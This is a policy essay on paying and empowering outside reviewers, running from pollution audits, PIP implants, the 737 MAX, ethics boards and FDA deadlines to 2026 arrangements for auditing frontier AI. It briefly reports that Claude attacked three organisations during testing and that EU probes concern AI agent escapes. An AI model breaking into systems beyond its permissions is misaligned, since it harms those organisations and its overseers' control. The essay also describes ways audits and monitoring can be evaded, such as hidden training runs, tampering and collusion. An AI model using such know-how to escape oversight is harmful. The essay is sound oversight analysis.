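The best evidence on paying reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The High Court of Gujarat set up the system in 1996 with several safeguards. Auditors need a certificate, no team may audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm may audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certificate for filing a false report.

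These safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

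With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. About half of the plants carried on as before. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
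- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants audited under the old rules. For particulate matter, a dangerous air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

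The new rules made such false readings about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. These firms knew how to measure pollution, so the old reports were bad because of incentives rather than a lack of skill. The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

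The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

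This pattern fits how the regulator punishes plants. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mostly at plants that had reason to fear punishment.

This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers assigned the rules at random and had someone else check whether the reports were true. But they tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and do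 no more work. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the benefits at $7,300, an estimate that depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

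### A certifier that announced its visits

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From late 2002, PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. DW's *PIP breast implants* puts the number of women affected at about 300,000, in as many as 65 countries, and mentions a British report that found the implants ruptured twice as often as others.

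PIP's records contained good evidence of the fraud. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. Employees deleted purchases of the industrial gel from the company's database but did not invent purchases of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during visits between 2004 and 2009 and missed the discrepancy. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French health regulator discovered the fraud in a two-day inspection in March 2010.

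In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and that its own job was to check the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants. The criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argued that comparing gel orders with production was complicated, and that the recorded rupture rate was about average until late 2009. If TÜV is right about the rupture rate, a reviewer who waited for signs of harm would have waited seven years.

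The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) concerned a German patient who sued the certifier TÜV for €40,000. The court held that a notified body, as such certifiers are called in EU law, has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the rules, the body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

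French patients did better. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015 but found it liable in 2021 (summarised in the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It threw out the damages because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon. EFE reports that in January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, and that the women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years.

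The PIP case is much weaker evidence than Gujarat that payment by the client biases reports. The courts found that TÜV was careless, not that it favoured a customer, and nobody has compared PIP's implants with similar devices whose certifiers had independent funding. The case is better evidence for the value of surprise visits, because the fraud relied on advance notice. The European regulation that replaced the old directive requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

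The case also shows a weakness in relying on liability to keep reviewers careful. The final awards came 21 years after the visit at which TÜV should have noticed the problem, and a manager deciding how thorough to be may not worry much about paying damages two decades later.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who check the aircraft on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This makes sense because these employees know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and American aviation became very safe under this system.

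In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how new software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, bad readings triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

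The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's arrangements did not give enough independence to the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. FAA engineers also struggled to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees.

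Congressional staff from both parties were harsher. In preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), under a Democratic chairman, said the main problems included the delegated employees' conflicts of interest, pressure to keep up production and Boeing's concealment of crucial information. An investigation for the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that even after two crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of the FAA's decision on whether to let the plane fly again.

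Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of 2020. It requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating the approval of critical new systems, and gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturer's employees do delegated work. The chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) promised to push the FAA to implement the act without delay. The inspector general made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open, one of which is to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

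It is hard to tell how much these changes have helped. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The fault was in manufacturing, not in the design the FAA had certified, but it suggests that oversight of Boeing may still have been lax.

The 737 MAX shows that delegating safety review to a manufacturer's employees can fail badly, but not how often it does. Nobody has counted the faults that such employees caught on other aircraft, and the FAA's own engineers might also have missed the fault in the MAX.

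### Capture and dependence

The House committee's final report blames the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture, the drift of a review body towards serving those it reviews. The inspector general's findings partly support a more innocent explanation, that the FAA depended on Boeing for information it did not get. Unlike a captured regulator, which gives way after learning of a problem or takes care not to find out, a dependent regulator would act if it knew, but the people who could tell it work for the company.

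Regulatory capture and dependence on a company for information are hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead to mistakes in the industry's favour. A dependent regulator makes such mistakes because companies are quicker to pass on good news than bad. One way to distinguish the two is to look at what the regulator does once it has the information. The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS before the Lion Air crash looks like dependence. After the crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested that without a fix the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That could have been capture, or an honest but mistaken belief that a warning would be enough for the time being. Boeing's influence on the later simulator tests is harder to attribute to ignorance, because by then everyone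 involved knew what MCAS could do.

It matters whether a regulator is captured by companies or dependent on them for information, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. A dependent regulator needs more people who understand the technology, but many of them will come from the industry, and some will hope to return to it. A regulator that refuses to hire such people is safer from capture but has to rely more on what companies tell it.

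The Gujarat experiment partly avoided this problem. The engineering colleges that repeated the readings had plenty of experience measuring pollution because they audited the state's larger polluters. But the rules did not allow them to audit plants of the size in the experiment, so they had no clients among those plants to please.

### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards, the model for Yampolskiy's AI review boards, can forbid a study before it starts. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. These studies provide much evidence about how boards work and how much their decisions vary, but none measured how well boards protect research participants.

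Review boards can treat the same study very differently. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes a low-risk study of clinics that needed approval at 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the paperwork. Most of the changes boards demanded were to the wording of consent forms.

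The boards all applied the same federal rules to the same study, so at least some must have misjudged how much scrutiny it needed. The teams in the reactor exercise compared their reasoning afterwards, but nobody asked the boards to do so.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the US had about 2,300 such boards. The office that oversees federally funded research on human subjects did only three or four routine inspections a year, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, averaged 133. Neither agency had decided how to assess whether boards protect participants, and the GAO recommended that they look for a way to do so.

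For an earlier investigation in 2009, GAO staff invented a medical device company and a risky study in which surgeons would pour a gel into patients' abdomens after operations. They sent the proposal to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards approve bad proposals, but such a test is cheap, and it measures how well boards protect patients much more directly than review time does.

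According to the 2023 report, commercial boards' share of reviews of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Researchers or their sponsors choose and pay these boards, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, which encourages leniency. University boards have an incentive to delay, because people will ask why a board approved a study if a participant dies, but hardly anyone will ask about a useful study that started a year late. One would therefore expect a system that uses both kinds of board to be too lenient with some studies and too slow with others.

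Ethics boards may still protect people. Researchers may drop their worst ideas because they know a board would reject them, and studies of submitted proposals cannot measure this effect. Medical research has also become much less abusive since boards became compulsory, although laws, journals and professional attitudes changed too.

### Deadlines, and a reviewer who kept saying no

Reviewers may run out of time even when nobody pays them to be lenient. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which has agreed in return to decide on most applications by a fixed deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and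 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern was still there. A 2012 study of more drugs, also led by Carpenter, found the same pattern.

The effect is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to rely on. Withdrawals are rare, so the 95% range in the original study ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The cause is also unclear. Reviewers may work less carefully as a deadline approaches, or the drugs still undecided at that point may be the difficult ones. Relaxing the deadline would help only if the first explanation is right.

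The most famous success of drug review also involved a deadline. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed the drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time the deadline approached, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which started a new 60-day period. The company complained to her superiors, but they did not overrule her. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following year.

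Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children around the world. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, had not predicted the birth defects. She first objected to weak data and then worried about reports of nerve damage. She could still block the drug because the burden was on the company to show that it was safe. This is an advantage of review, because engineers have often failed to foresee the failure that eventually happened. The same rule would have delayed a harmless drug with equally poor data, and few people would remember the reviewer responsible for that delay.

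### Which of these lessons apply to AI

The evidence is strongest for random rechecks, which suit the parts of AI review where a second team can repeat a measurement, such as a benchmark score or the number of dangerous questions that get past a filter. Like penalties for lying, they would do little to improve risk estimates.

Rechecks also deter less when a reviewer does only a few reviews. If an audit team in Gujarat files 15 false audits in a year, and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the team has about a 4% chance of avoiding any recheck. At the same recheck rate, an AI evaluator who writes three dishonest reports a year would have a 51% chance. An AI review body would therefore need to recheck a larger share of reports, or check many separate results within each one.

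Paying evaluators from a central fund should be fairly easy to copy, if someone will pay into it. Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms that could all do the same job, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better in fields like this. That seems sensible, but their experiment did not test it, and an evaluator who spends years with one developer may come to share its views.

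The Gujarat result also depended on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Better incentives might well make AI evaluators more honest, but the experiment gives little reason to expect developers to change their behaviour unless someone can act on the reports.

The other cases are analogies more than evidence. Developers' internal safety teams are in much the same position as Boeing's delegated employees, but one aircraft is too little evidence to judge how often such people give in to their employer. A surprise visit could have caught PIP because a factory's supply of silicone is hard to hide at short notice. The equivalent for AI might be unannounced access to training records and incident reports. A company could hide these more quickly, although deleting them might leave traces.

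Holding reviewers liable would probably work less well for AI than it did for implants. More than 6,000 women failed to prove that they had received the certified product, even though it was, or had been, inside their bodies. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, and then that its auditor should have noticed the danger.

If deadlines do make drug reviewers careless, AI reviewers may be at greater risk, since they often have days or weeks while the FDA has most of a year. There is also hardly any evidence on how well ethics boards protect people, so their record can't justify copying them.

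A review body for AI could collect better evidence while it operates. There are too few frontier developers to experiment by putting half of them under different rules, but one safety report may contain dozens of claims. The body could tell evaluators that it will recheck certain claims, chosen at random, and also recheck some of the others without telling them. If evaluators were more accurate about the claims they expected someone to check, the body would know it needed to check more.

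## The review arrangements that exist for AI

Most outside review of frontier models happens because the developers agree to it. People who work on AI safety have wanted more of it for years. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them. The researchers chose the 92 people they invited, many of whom were probably already worried about AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Supporting an audit is also easy before anyone has specified who will conduct it and what they will examine, and those questions are still mostly open.

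### The White House accord

The main American commitment to outside review is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
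2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. But the text, as quoted by the National Law Review, says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

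The accord contained no dates, but Reuters reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on December 3. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

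The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. This could be useful, since an auditor might notice a gap in the standards before the company adopts them, but the auditor would then be judging standards it had helped to write.

The National Law Review lists what the accord leaves open, including what qualifications auditors need, what makes them independent, how they should test, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could keep its promise by paying a firm for two weeks to confirm that a written procedure for filtering biology questions exists, or by giving a team three months to try to get past the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably also keep it by counting the evaluators who already work inside them.

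Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar criticism. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent checks on quality. Reading the accord confirms that the gap exists. Her commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy, because stricter accreditation rules would bring work to firms like hers and could exclude small research groups that know more about AI models but less about formal auditing. Desai acknowledges that good reviews need both kinds of expertise.

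The accord has fewer safeguards than the old system in Gujarat, where factories also chose their own auditors, but the auditors needed a certificate that they could lose. An auditor under the accord has no licence to lose, and one who hides a fault is unlikely to be caught because nobody has to recheck the work. The main deterrent is damage to the auditor's reputation. That may be enough for an organisation like METR, which has little influence without its reputation, but it is less likely to be enough for a large firm whose other clients don't care about AI.

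### What the American government can do

The American government also tests models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, CAISI concentrates on threats to national security and has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a broader framework, also voluntary. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

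The White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed test of a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone build a weapon. But if the whole framework is secret, legislators can't tell how hard a model's tests were.

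Although the June order had ruled out compulsory licensing, the government told Anthropic ten days later, on June 12, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. Presumably the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after working with Anthropic to improve security.

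The government can therefore keep a frontier model off the market without a review body. But it used export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals. They are poorly suited to safety decisions, since an order that applies only to foreigners does not stop an American from using the model to make a virus.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute therefore expects the requirement to be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Frances Kelsey also worked to a deadline, but she could restart it. An evaluator that cannot block a release has to rely on others to act on its findings.

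### State laws

California and New York have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the Californian law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor or creates a body that approves models before release. The laws help reviewers mainly by making developers publish commitments that someone can check.

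*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks covered by these state laws with those covered by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both fully cover information security risks, such as the theft of a model's weights. The code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, which the state laws cover only in part. The state laws leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but the code covers some of them.

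A state could also license private companies to verify developers' safety. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, originally proposed letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. Verifiers would risk losing their licences, but Gujarat's certificates had little effect while nobody rechecked the readings. Legal protection would give developers another reason to look for a lenient verifier.

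### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can force developers to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, test a model, require precautions, issue fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

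Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for its tests in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which is useful because a developer that knows the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

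The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out tests, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, probably because most people with the right skills have worked with a provider. The provider can object to an expert but can't choose one, which avoids the worst feature of the system in Gujarat, where firms chose their own auditors.

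A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's permission, so these powers do not amount to a licence. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. The burden of proof is therefore roughly the reverse of the one that let Kelsey block thalidomide.

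The scientific panel has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. The panel advises and cannot forbid anything, but if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

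*AI Scientific Panel* describes how the European Commission chose the panel's members for their expertise, limited the number from any one country, and favoured the underrepresented gender between equally qualified candidates. It does not mention testing the members' accuracy. Burgman's workshops suggest that the Commission will therefore struggle to know whose estimates to trust. The Commission could find out fairly easily by asking all 60 members to predict some test results beforehand.

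Staffing may be a larger problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its powers only if these are not enough. That may work well with cooperative developers, but a small office may have no realistic alternative.

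The first serious test of these powers may come soon. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies.

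Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the models were being tested when they broke into other systems. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over unreleased models, including those that worry many employees of both companies.

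### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who sees the report | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | None specified | A board committee; no duty to publish | Only the company |
| US government testing | The government | The government | Whatever the company agrees to | The government and the company, unless they share it | Nobody under the framework; export controls can in effect |
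| California and New York laws | No outside reviewer required | Not applicable | None for outside reviewers | The public sees the company's own disclosures | No approval needed before release |
| European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Up to that of an employee, after a formal decision | The Commission; the company sees findings against it before a fine | The Commission, if it finds grounds under the AI Act |

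The Commission is the most powerful reviewer and the only one with a legal right to deep access. By December it had held these powers for only four months, and how often it uses them matters more than the rules themselves. A company auditor with no legal rights could learn more in practice if the company cooperates, as METR's placement at Anthropic shows.

### What an audit could include

The narrowest form of outside review that researchers have proposed is a compliance review, which checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues, several of them from GovAI, compare options for who should conduct the review, what information reviewers should see and what should be published. They suggest versions ranging from minimal to comprehensive, and warn that reviews could leak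 secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

A framework might require a company to test a model's virology skills before release and to get a senior manager's approval if the score is high. A compliance reviewer would check the date of the test, the score and the manager's signature. The reviewer would not have to estimate how likely an attack is, which is the part of a safety judgement that experts do worst. But a company with a weak framework could pass easily. TÜV's job at PIP was also to check procedures, and it missed the fraud.

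Brundage and colleagues propose something much broader. They want auditors to use non-public information to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and the 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably do some of the auditing. Seven of the authors also sit on the Commission's scientific panel. These ties are not a reason to reject the proposal, but an endorsement from the panel would not be very independent.

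The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean the company is safe. The cost estimates are very rough, and the dates are forecasts Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Evidence needed | What it can still miss | Approximate cost | Feasible |
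|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing through an interface; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate deception | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work; some access to model internals; training and test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
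| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous monitoring; full access to every model; power to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | New methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

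For example, a company might claim that it never gives customers a model with dangerous virology skills without a working filter. At AAL-1, an auditor tests one model and its filter, reads the company's description of its procedures, and mostly believes it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of the decision to release, and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can see all the company's major training runs, and so might discover that one large customer has a version with no filter. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be lying. Inspectors arrive unannounced to check the computers, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden ones.

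Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's current placement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, including long access to staff and internal records, so that level now looks achievable where a company is willing. In January they considered AAL-4 infeasible, partly because there were no tools yet to verify what a company's hardware had been doing. They think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China, since neither side would trust the other's claims.

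Much of the paper is about the danger of judging a whole company by one model, which it calls an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter a week after the audit. Components that are each safe may be dangerous when combined, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets access to tools and works for hours. A company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly, in which case a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

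This is a good argument for auditing companies as well as models, and the 737 MAX supports it, since the danger came from how MCAS, a single sensor and the pilots interacted. But a wider audit can be shallower, because a team with three months to examine every model, the computers and the management will have less time for the virology test. Brundage and colleagues also do not have a complete method for combining the results into one judgement, and they call for research on this.

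### Who would check the auditors

NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an American government report from 2024, identified the certification of AI auditors as an area that needed development. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors.

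The power to inspect auditors' work and take away their accreditation is probably the most valuable part of this plan. It would make dishonest auditors more likely to get caught and give them more to lose if they are. Accreditation alone would be much less useful, because credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. The accreditation programme could make its certificates more informative by testing applicants on models with planted flaws.

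It's less clear that the plan would stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. But they bar companies from paying their own auditors only at AAL-3 and above, so a company could still pay at the two lower levels, which they consider achievable soonest. They call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

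They also prefer private auditors to government ones, both to avoid concentrating too much power over AI in one institution and because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. With so few companies to review, competition between private auditors may also reward leniency more than skill.

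Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an arrangement between the two. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes his July 2026 proposal for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a body could collect money from all the developers and assign auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that no auditor would depend on pleasing one client. But the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, and Hassabis runs one of the companies they would review. The auditors might be willing to criticise one developer for being less careful than the others, but reluctant to conclude that all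 of them were taking too much risk.

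## What is gained and lost when a review body decides

Under most existing arrangements, the company that made a frontier model decides whether to release it. Giving a review body a veto instead would stop some dangerous projects, but it would also stop some harmless ones by mistake and delay the rest.

### Adding up the effects

Let p be the probability that a project is unsafe, L the loss if an unsafe project goes ahead, and B the benefit if a safe one does. The body stops a share s of unsafe projects and wrongly stops a share f of safe ones. D is the average cost of the delay. Compared with letting every project go ahead, the average gain from review is

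psL − (1 − p)fB − D.

The first term is the harm that the body prevents, and the second is the benefit people lose when it stops a safe project.

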